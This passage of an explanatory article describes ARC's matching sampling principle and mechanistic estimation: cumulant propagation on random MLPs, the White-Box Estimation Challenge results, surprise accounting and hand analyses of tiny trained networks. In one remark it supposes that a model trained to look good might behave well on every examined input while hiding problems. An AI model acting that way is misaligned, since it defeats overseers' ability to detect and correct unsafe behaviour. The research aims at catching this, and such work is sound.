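Without the third condition, the principle would be nearly trivial, because sampling already satisfies the first two on average and requires no explanation of the model. The claim therefore depends entirely on what "mechanistic" means, and Winer writes that ARC does not "have a clear definition" of the word.

Neyman describes a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average output from the network's structure, and so finds why the average has that value. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling would give the same answer even if someone had deliberately scrambled the network's code to make it unreadable. Anyone trying to prove something about the network efficiently would first have to undo the scrambling.

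Neyman suggests a rule of thumb that a mechanistic estimator avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but says that this is not entirely correct. Banning only randomness would be too weak, because a program could run the network on a fixed list of inputs that merely looks random and average the results. The program would be deterministic, but it would still assume that other inputs behave like those on the list.

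ARC's usual test concerns that assumption. Under this test, an output the estimator has seen may count only for itself, as in Neyman's example of the hundred outputs of 1. Winer applies the same test to a problem in number theory. Each whole number has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value over all numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

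Suppose someone calculates the value for 1,000 randomly chosen numbers and gets +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480. Sampling divides the total, 40, by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. A mechanistic estimator based on the presumption that the values are balanced and unrelated divides the same 40 by 2³⁰, because the other billion values still have an expected total of 0, and estimates about 0.00000004. Both methods used the same random numbers, so choosing inputs at random does not make a method inductive. Here the mechanistic estimate is much closer to the truth, because the average is very near 0. If the presumption had been wrong, the mechanistic estimate would have been badly wrong, and the 1,000 values would have barely corrected it.

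Ignoring samples when deciding what to believe would be foolish, and ARC does not recommend it. Christiano and colleagues write that a thousand outputs of 1 in a row are much more convincing than a heuristic estimate that the average is near 1, since the heuristic argument might have overlooked something. They forbid the estimator from generalising from samples only so that its accuracy tests the explanation. An estimator that could fall back on samples would give the right answer whether or not anyone had explained the network. Winer adds that relying on samples could miss safety problems, because a model trained to look good might behave well on every input that anyone examines.

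### Finding the explanation during training

Knowing that a good explanation exists is of little use if nobody can find it, so Neyman gives a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T starts from a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data, and produces the weights θ = T(s). An explaining algorithm E starts from the same seed and produces the explanation π = E(s). E's running time is at most a constant times T's. The error bound now applies to the average over both seeds and contexts.

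E is meant to follow the training run and record structure as training builds it into the weights. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining a model would take twice as much computation as training it alone. Neyman considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

G does not have to check that π is true. A false π could therefore make G's estimate wrong, whereas in the proofs by Gross and colleagues a false explanation still gives a valid bound, though a low one. Neyman allows G to skip the check because some true explanations cannot be checked quickly. Suppose T tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The average is high because of the selection, and the network's weights may contain no structure that explains it. E has access to the selection process and can report it, but G has to accept the report without checking it.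 In a version where G could check such claims, Neyman would allow it extra time in proportion to the number of weights. For the small networks in ARC's contest, this would be a factor of 524,288, and Neyman does not expect a factor like that to be practical.

In place of a check, "train and explain" offers accuracy on average over training runs. An individual run could still produce a network whose estimate is far off. ARC works with several versions of the principle, which differ in where the weights come from:

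| Version | Weights | Explanation | What the error is averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | Any, including the most awkward | The best one of the permitted length | Contexts |
| Train and explain | Whatever the training algorithm produces | Found in time comparable to training | Contexts and training seeds |
| Average case | Random | None | Weights |

An especially demanding special case of the main version replaces the network with an arbitrary computer program that stops after a million steps. An estimator that worked for every such program would also work for every network architecture, because a program can carry out any network's calculations. If the programs are random and come with no explanations, the estimator must itself find whatever structure they have.

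In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano conjectures that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with additional computation than the best empirical method does. This is bolder than the matching sampling principle because mechanistic estimates must do more than match the empirical method, and because that method may be stronger than plain sampling, such as importance sampling.

### What is still missing

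The principle assumes that inputs are random bits or come from some other distribution that is easy to write down, but real prompts do not come from such a distribution. Neyman suggests putting a generative model in front of the network to turn random bits into, for example, pictures of animals, and analysing the two together. The result would apply to real pictures only as well as the generative model imitates them.

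Winer would learn about the inputs from data. No analysis of a model's weights can reveal whether people ask for homework help more often than relationship advice. Winer accepts sampling here because training has shaped the model to look good to people, and might have shaped it to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. The rule would then be to learn the input distribution from samples and deduce the model's behaviour on it.

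This can also make better use of the samples. Suppose the input X is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0, and we want to estimate the average of ReLU(X). Averaging the neuron's outputs on T samples gives a mean squared error of about 0.34/T. Using the samples only to estimate the mean of X, and then calculating the average of ReLU(X) from that estimate, gives about 0.25/T. The gain depends on knowing that the inputs are normal, and nobody has a comparably simple description of what people type into a chatbot. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

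The explanation π also has no settled form. In covariance propagation it can be a list of pairs to track, but such a list cannot express every kind of structure. Winer's best guess is that the explanation would be some form of compression. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero has many weights, but a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could regenerate them all. That program would take far too long to run as part of an estimate, so a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

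This is still speculation. In 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and turning it into advice for an estimator, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has made the most progress on random networks, where training has added no structure and the estimator needs no explanation.

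## Random networks: whether deduction can beat sampling

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats random networks as the base case of something like a proof by induction. Every network is random before training starts, and a method that works at that point might then be updated after each training step. ARC has beaten sampling on random networks, but only when they are wide and not too deep.

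Wu and colleagues at ARC study MLPs with n neurons in each layer and L hidden layers. They draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and each of the n input numbers from a standard normal distribution. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate the average of each output over all inputs. The task would be trivial if the average were also taken over the weights, because positive and negative weights are equally likely in the last layer and the answer would always be 0. In a particular network, the averages differ from 0 by amounts that depend on all its weights.

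### Carrying a distribution through the layers

Cumulant propagation carries an approximate description of all the inputs through the network at once, whereas an ordinary run carries a single input. The description consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of E[XYZ] that their means and covariances do not account for. Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers, so the sum is nearly normal and a few low-order cumulants describe it well.

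The method has four steps, with a number K that sets the highest order to track.

1. Start with the input distribution. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Apply the weights. If Z = WX, then the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ is the sum of WᵢₐWⱼᵦ Cov(Xₐ, Xᵦ) over all a and b. Third-order cumulants follow the same rule with three weights in each term, and so on. This step is exact.
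3. Apply the activation function, such as ReLU. This step is approximate.
4. Drop every cumulant above order K and return to step 2 for the next layer. After the last layer, report the means.

The third step relies on Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. They are uncorrelated with one another when x is standard normal, so one can write ReLU as a sum of them and handle each term separately:

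ReLU(x) = 0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x² − 1) + …

Take two neurons whose incoming sums are standard normal with correlation ρ. After ReLU, their covariance is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + terms in ρ⁴ and higher.

In a network of width 256, ρ is typically around 1/√256, or 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so keeping only the first gives an error of about 2%. The error is smaller in wider networks.

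This shortcut fails for the covariance of a neuron with itself, which is its variance, because ρ is then 1 however wide the network is. The first term gives 0.25, but the true variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341, so the shortcut misses more than a quarter of it. The next layer adds up n of these errors, each multiplied by a squared weight that averages 2/n, so the total does not shrink as n grows. Higher-order cumulants have the same problem whenever a neuron appears in them more than once.

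Wu and colleagues fixed this with what they call power cumulants. They treat the square of a neuron's output as a separate quantity, and expand the square of the activation function instead of multiplying two truncated expansions. For a variance, this reduces to a one-dimensional integral that they can solve exactly. They handle cubes and higher powers similarly. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order up, such as the layer's total variance when K = 1. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

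### A gain equal to the width

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with independent normal weights, a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions. In both, the tolerance ε may shrink as the width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. By the first theorem, cumulant propagation achieves a mean squared error of order ε², averaged over the random weights, in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes the same order of time, since it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. The second theorem also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². A faster version of the method then takes time of order n/ε², which beats sampling by a factor of n.

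Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/nᴷ and takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Sampling needs nᴷ runs, or nᴷ⁺² operations, to reach the same error, so it is n times slower. But if the tolerance is slightly stricter than 1/nᴷ, the cumulant method has to go up to order K + 1, which takes n times as many operations and makes it only as fast as sampling. The faster version stores cumulants of order three and above in a compressed form that saves a factor of n without changing the answer, so it is still faster than sampling at the stricter tolerance.

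The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe the proofs can be extended to it. The assumption of a fixed number of layers is a more serious restriction. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Doubling the depth L could then multiply this relative error by 8 when K = 3, while the error of sampling would not change.

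The theorems do not establish how wide a network must be, so Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. They compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion (2³⁴) runs. With 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With 4 hidden layers the advantage was a factor of 10 to 100, and with 8 the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly, a standard technique called quasi-Monte Carlo, improved sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Counting operations somewhat favours cumulant propagation, because its code is not optimised and often took longer to run than sampling did.

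The estimates can also guide training, because one can calculate how they change when a weight changes. Wu and colleagues used them to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. The student learned without any sampled inputs, but slightly less efficiently than with training on samples. They suggest that this is because their guarantees no longer hold once training starts to change the weights. The networks were also very narrow, and cumulant propagation does badly on narrow networks even when their weights are random.

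### Products of random functions

Step 2 of cumulant propagation is an exact calculation, and step 4 discards whatever matters least. ARC calls any method that alternates in this way a deduction–projection estimator. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, it applies the idea to averages of the form

E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)],

where the c's are random but known and the average is over x.

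In one example, each c is a random direction, and F is 1 when x lies in the half-space c points into and 0 otherwise. The average is then the chance that k neurons in a random layer are all on. If the neurons were independent, this chance would be 1/2ᵏ. For two neurons with correlation ρ, it is exactly 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), but there is no comparably simple formula for many neurons.

Another example is counting the solutions of a random logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause names three true-or-false variables and rules out one of the eight combinations of their values, and so an eighth of all assignments. With 20 variables and 40 clauses, the estimate under the presumption of independence is 2²⁰ × (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 5,000 solutions. A better estimate has to allow for clauses that share variables.

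ARC multiplies in one factor at a time, simplifying the partial product after each one. The distribution of the remaining factors is known, so ARC can calculate which parts of the partial product are likely to affect the final average and keep only those. For half-spaces and 3-SAT, the results roughly match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. They compare less well for the permanent, a sum over all the ways to choose one entry from each row and column of a matrix.

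### An open contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd made estimating random MLPs a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. An entry's score, where lower is better, is its mean squared error on the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses. Using less than a set minimum share does not improve the score further.

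The networks in Phase 1, which ran until 31 July, were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. Plain sampling with that budget has a mean squared error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, so its typical error is 0.0008 on outputs that vary by about 0.2 from run to run.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the public write-ups, found that cumulant propagation did poorly at this depth. The accuracy gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. Successive doublings of the depth multiplied its error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. The fourth-order method ran out of memory.

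According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, an error in a neuron's estimated mean passes to the next layer at about the same size, so errors accumulate over 32 layers. The participant trim_qewas tested this by supplying the true means and covariances at every layer. The estimator would then have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than any valid entry with a public write-up. But supplying only the true variances made the error 8.5 times worse, because the errors in the variances had been partly cancelling other errors. This makes the method hard to repair one piece at a time. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports replacing an analytic estimator with a carefully balanced sampler that scored 23 times better.

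The most successful approach with public write-ups used a fixed list of inputs. Multiplying the input of these networks by a positive number r multiplies the output by r, because ReLU behaves this way and the networks have no constant terms. The length and direction of a normal input are independent, so

E[M(X)] = E[length of X] × E[M(direction of X)].

The first factor is a known constant, about 16 for 256 inputs, which leaves an average over directions. Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, known as a Kerdock set. It consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, with each axis used in both directions. Any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86 degrees, so the directions are spread very evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with this approach.

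*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes two entries. The mechanistic one was an improved version of cumulant propagation. The other ran the network on the Kerdock directions, skipped neurons that hardly ever switched on, and used an analytic estimate at the ninth layer to correct the final average. The correction lowered the error by 17.6%, so deduction was useful here as an aid to running the network.

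| Phase 1 method | Mean squared error | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi, mechanistic | 26.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| skye_nygaard, Kerdock directions | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi, Kerdock directions with corrections | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| First place on the public leaderboard, method unpublished | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

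The write-ups are a biased sample of what participants know. One author counted 864 submissions that scored better than the author's own, nearly all undocumented. The public scores may also be unreliable. marius_binner (2026), in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones, which is hard to explain by chance. Two entries with implausibly low errors disappeared from the top of the leaderboard in August, when AIcrowd recalculated the scores. The held-out evaluation, on networks new to every entry, was still in progress when Phase 2 began.

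### Wider and shallower

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the best methods in Phase 1 had mostly been variations of sampling, and that the new shape would make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, it should fall by a factor of 8³ = 512 when K = 3.

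An experiment by jamesrahenry supports the idea that a network's shape determines which method is more accurate. It compared a simple analytic estimate with sampling at five widths and seven depths, giving both methods the same amount of computation. Sampling became more accurate at a depth below 24 when the width was 64, but not until a depth of at least 48 when the width was 1,024. At the Phase 1 shape, the two were about equally accurate. However, that comparison used only 512 sampled runs. With 65,000, sampling becomes far more accurate, while the simple analytic estimate does not improve with extra computation.

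The change of shape reversed the result. On 10 September, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, described an entry that tracks third-order cumulants and was then in about tenth place. Its mean squared error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for ARC's second-order example, and its score was about 200 times better than that of plain sampling. An early entry, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), had blended three parts second-order propagation with one part sampling, and improved on its baseline by only 25%.

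ARC's third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget, so much of 504aldo's work went into reducing its computation. Each ReLU layer adds a departure from the normal distribution, and every later layer transforms it. 504aldo stores these departures separately and compresses the older ones, which need fewer numbers. When 504aldo instead discarded all but the four most recent, the error rose to about 10⁻⁶, which was too high.

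Submissions closed on 17 October. On 10 September, marius_binner led with slightly lower error than 504aldo and substantially less compute, using a method 504aldo could not identify. These standings come from the public leaderboard, while the prizes depend on a fresh run on unseen networks. Even so, the choice of public networks is unlikely to explain a 200-fold gap between two families of methods. For random networks, deduction can clearly beat sampling at one realistic size, but the best published attempts at deduction lost to sampling at another.

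### Whether fixed points are mechanistic

The Kerdock directions are hard to classify in ARC's terms. They involve no random or pseudorandom numbers, so they pass Neyman's rule of thumb for a mechanistic estimator. But skye_nygaard calls the set "static, network-independent", and someone could write down the whole list before seeing any weights. The set uses the symmetry of the inputs and the simple scaling of ReLU, which all these networks share, so it doesn't explain why one network's average is higher than another's.

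This method is partly deductive. As a small example, take a standard normal x. Averaging a function at two points, −1 and 1, gives the exact mean for every polynomial up to degree 3. For x², the two-point average and the true mean are both 1. For x⁴, the two-point average is 1 but the true mean is 3, and for ReLU it is 0.5 instead of 0.399. The Kerdock directions are exact for polynomials up to degree 5 on the sphere. If a network were such a polynomial, averaging its 66,048 outputs would amount to a proof. But trim_qewas found that 10% to 16% of the variance in the contest's networks comes from degree 7 and above. For that part, the method assumes that untested directions resemble the tested ones, which is the inductive step that ARC wants to exclude.

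The assumption is reasonable for random weights, because they are drawn without regard to these directions. It fails if someone chooses the weights after seeing the list. They could build a network that behaves perfectly near all 66,048 directions and badly everywhere else, so the estimate would always be wrong. Fresh random samples would reveal the bad behavior almost immediately. A fixed list can therefore match sampling on average over random networks, but it cannot satisfy the main version of the matching sampling principle, which must hold for every setting of the weights.

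The participant kaileh57 proved that no other fixed set of 66,048 directions or fewer could improve on the Kerdock set by more than about 0.02%. The proof concerns average error over idealised, infinitely wide random networks, and it assumes that no direction has a negative weight. The first-place entry had about a fifth of the error of the best Kerdock methods, so jamesrahenry suspects that it adapts to each network in some way.

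Team Puffi found that adapting the sets of axes to each network could greatly reduce the error. When its members used the correct answers to choose 38 of the sets for each network, the error fell to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, but every selection rule they tried without the answers failed. They hope to choose the directions from a "mechanistic understanding of the network". Such a rule would be much closer to what ARC wants, though it would still run the network on chosen inputs.

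The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't draw a sharp line between deduction and sampling. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) describe a separate prize for the method that ARC thinks most improves its understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code, but clever sampling can qualify if it relies on "interesting structural observations". These criteria are sensible for awarding a prize but weak as a definition, because they leave the decision to the judges, and the matching sampling principle needs a condition that someone could check.

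Fitted constants are another borderline case. 504aldo's entry never runs the network it is analysing, but it uses 16 constants fitted to eight other networks to predict fourth-order cumulants from covariances. This halved the error, but 504aldo does not know why the relationship holds. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry also has fitted coefficients, which the team defends by comparison with physics, where a coefficient sometimes stands in for a complicated process. Both entries derive most of their answer from the weights and the rest from fitting to similar networks, so they depend on the next network being similar too.

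Training breaks that similarity. ARC's method starts from a normal distribution and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, which are the largest when the weights are random. In a trained network, particular higher-order departures can matter much more. ARC suspects that explaining a trained network would require identifying which ones to track.

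## Trained networks: the evidence from very small models

Nobody has a general method for finding the departures that matter in a trained network, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been studying networks small enough to analyze by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks with short algorithms. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. ARC thinks researchers who still have that goal have put too much work into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do every task in the collection, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand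 these networks.

ARC had already worked with trained networks. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) estimated the average probability assigned to the right answer by the small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. But ARC compared these estimates with the proven bounds rather than with sampling. In late 2025, ARC reported progress towards matching sampling on trained two-layer MLPs.

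For ARC, explaining why a trained network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy. If a network has to choose between ten positions, guessing 10% accuracy is a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. ARC judges better estimates either by comparing their mean squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation, or by measuring how much of the network's performance they leave as coincidence.

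### Counting surprise

ARC calls that count surprise accounting, and measures it in bits. An event with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries 10. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation covers every fact the explanation relies on that could have been different. The surprise given the explanation covers whatever is still unlikely about the network's performance once those facts are known. ARC compares the two to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, except that the two surprises are both measured in bits and can be added.

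ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
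| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125%. Including the pattern of AND and OR gates shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR is too.

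The pattern of NOT gates is real, and the complete explanation needs it, but describing it on its own takes 15 bits and saves only 15.08. The remaining pattern takes 7 bits to describe and saves 91. Someone who had found everything except the remaining pattern would have a correct account of much of the mechanism, but would still be almost as surprised by the result as before.

ARC says that an explanation gives full understanding if its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks applies 10 bits of optimisation, which can produce a 10-bit coincidence with no deeper reason. By this standard, a lookup table can fully explain memorised facts if nothing shorter accounts for them.

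The criterion's weakness is that nobody can directly measure how many bits of optimisation a training run applied. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit, but it is usually much higher than the actual number.

### Ten parameters

ARC has spent longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update the same set of neurons after each. With d neurons and a list of n numbers, the update for each number x is

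h ← ReLU(Ah + bx),

where h holds the neurons' activations and starts at zero. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position as Ch and answers with the highest. The matrix A has d² weights, b has d and C has nd. The numbers in the list are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

The smallest network in this family has two neurons and 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 parameters. It takes two numbers as input and has to find the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets this wrong for about one list in 13,000.

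ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the weights in b became 1 and −1, which does not change the network's answers. The signs and rough sizes of the other weights then suggested a perfect version, in which every weight is 1 or −1. After this version reads x₀ and x₁, its neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). On the list 3, 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. The output weights turn these final values into scores of −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, which holds the smaller number.

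In the trained network the weights are less tidy, and both neurons can be on at once when x₀ and x₁ are close. ARC showed that the possible inputs, drawn as points on a plane, fall into six wedges. In each wedge, the difference between the two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

with a₀ and a₁ both positive. Four of the wedges lie entirely to one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and there the answer is always right. The other two contain the line. If a₀ and a₁ were equal in those two wedges, the network would never make a mistake, but they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

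This is enough to calculate the error rate. The network changes its answer at the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ instead of at x₀ = x₁. Near 45 degrees, a difference of 1/2,048 in slope is an angle of 1/4,096 of a radian. The normal distribution looks the same in every direction, so the chance of an input between the two lines is the angle's share of a full turn. Adding the two wedges gives

2 × (1/4,096)/(2π) ≈ 1/12,900,

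which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four wedges away from the line.
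- 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the two wedges on the line, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits. Rescaling the neurons adds nothing to it because rescaling works for any weights, and the calculation is so close to exact that it leaves almost no surprise. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal, but nobody measured the optimisation. The total could also be 36, because the comparisons in the four outer wedges follow from the sizes of the weights in A, which ARC had already checked.

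ARC describes this analysis as fairly brute-force because it goes through the wedges one at a time. This is not a problem with six wedges, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. Checking each region would soon take more bits than storing the weights, and more computation than sampling.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many regions for ARC to accept a region-by-region check as an explanation, so the researchers looked for approximate symmetries. If swapping two neurons, and changing the inputs to match, leaves the weights almost unchanged, then a result about one region also holds approximately for its mirror image. This is still deduction, because the similarity between the checked and unchecked regions is inferred from the weights.

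ARC produced two estimates of the accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands the network fully, but is less sure of this than it is for the ten-parameter network. The researchers also used the analysis to build a better network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

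### Five neurons out of sixteen

The method fails on a network with 432 parameters because the network has too many regions to go through, even using symmetries. This network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC therefore looked for parts of it that carry out recognisable computations, as circuit researchers do.

Neurons 2 and 4 (ARC numbers them from 0) work almost separately from the rest, and their approximate updates are

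neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum. Neuron 2 stores the largest number before the newest one, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the newest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. On the list 1.2, 0.5, 2.0, the pair goes from (0, 1.2) to (1.2, 0) to (1.2, 0.8), and the final sum is 2.0. If every number so far is negative, the sum is 0.

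Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the newest. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-newest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-newest. These quantities are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. In the list above, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 2.0, 2.0 and 1.2. ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that computes all ten of these maxima and is right 99% of the time.

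By the usual standards of circuit research, this is a good result. ARC derived the five neurons' roles from the weights, and the idea behind them leads to a network that works better than the original. But this explanation does not give the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. ARC also has not worked out how the small errors in its approximations build up as the network reads the list.

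Sampling sets a demanding standard for mechanistic estimates here. Using the hand-built network's 99% accuracy as an estimate for the trained network gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. Sampling has a typical error of that size after only about 33 runs, because √(0.953 × 0.047/33) is about 0.037. One run takes 2,880 multiplications, so an ordinary laptop can do a million runs in seconds, which reduces the typical error to about 0.02 percentage points.

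A correct account of part of a circuit therefore need not yield a useful number. The pattern of NOT gates was likewise true and necessary, but it explained almost nothing until someone found the rest. Estimating accuracy poses a further difficulty because the five neurons help explain how the network gets the right answer, while an estimate has to account for the 4.7% of lists it gets wrong.

ARC has challenged other researchers to devise a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same computation, and would consider success a major research breakthrough. A program that always prints "95.3%" would have no error on this one network, so ARC measures the error over many copies of the network, with enough noise added to their weights to change their accuracy significantly. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds is another possible test,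 but it takes more computation.

### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

Two readers took up the problem in the comments on ARC's announcement. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the input each receives from the other neurons is close to

αM + β max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far and S the second-largest. The coefficients α and β depend on the neuron and on how long ago M appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance, or about 95% on some subsets of the inputs. But the reader found it by fitting a formula to the network's activations, which the Alignment Research Center would not count as mechanistic, and could only partly explain how the weights produce it. The reader also had not worked out how the network remembers where the second-largest number was, and gave no estimate of the accuracy, by deduction or by going through cases.

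Martin Keane explained more of how the network works. Removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network, so no small group of neurons performs the task alone. In Keane's account, the activations move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter as large encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

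Another commenter replied by asking Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once that pattern is fixed, every ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so each step is a matrix multiplication and several steps combine into a single matrix. Each of the 90 possible placements of the two largest numbers among ten positions has its own matrix. Three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the scores when the largest number comes first, and one direction accounts for 87% to 93% when it comes second.

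This is closer to what ARC wants, because the matrices come from the weights. It also partly enumerates cases, though 90 would be manageable. The larger problem is that the patterns of active neurons also depend on the other eight numbers. Keane had found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when those eight are set to zero. So the network's mistakes come from the numbers this simplified account leaves out, and Keane's comments don't include an estimate of how often those mistakes occur.

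Jacob Hilton's talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (31 August 2026) presented matching sampling on such networks as a practical intermediate target on the way to understanding a frontier model. The abstract calls this "surprisingly difficult to achieve" and mentions no solution. None appears to have been published by early December, so ARC's challenge seems unmet.

ARC expects that a solution would combine the search for features with the use of symmetries, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the analysis. Wu and colleagues also suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part. For neurons 2 and 4, the structured part might record that their four weights are close to 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the random part would cover the small differences. ARC hopes the weights could then be treated as a typical draw from a distribution with this structure,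 so that methods like those for random networks would apply.

The 432-parameter network would be a poor place to try this. It reads ten numbers one at a time, which makes it effectively ten layers deep, and it is only 16 neurons wide, so its ratio of depth to width is 5/8. ARC's methods for random networks already did worse than sampling at a ratio of 1/8. The network also uses the same weights at every step, so errors that would be unrelated in an ordinary random network could reinforce each other. A larger trained network might be easier for ARC, at least in this respect. But in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates that finding explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than training.

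### Whether an explanation needs a number

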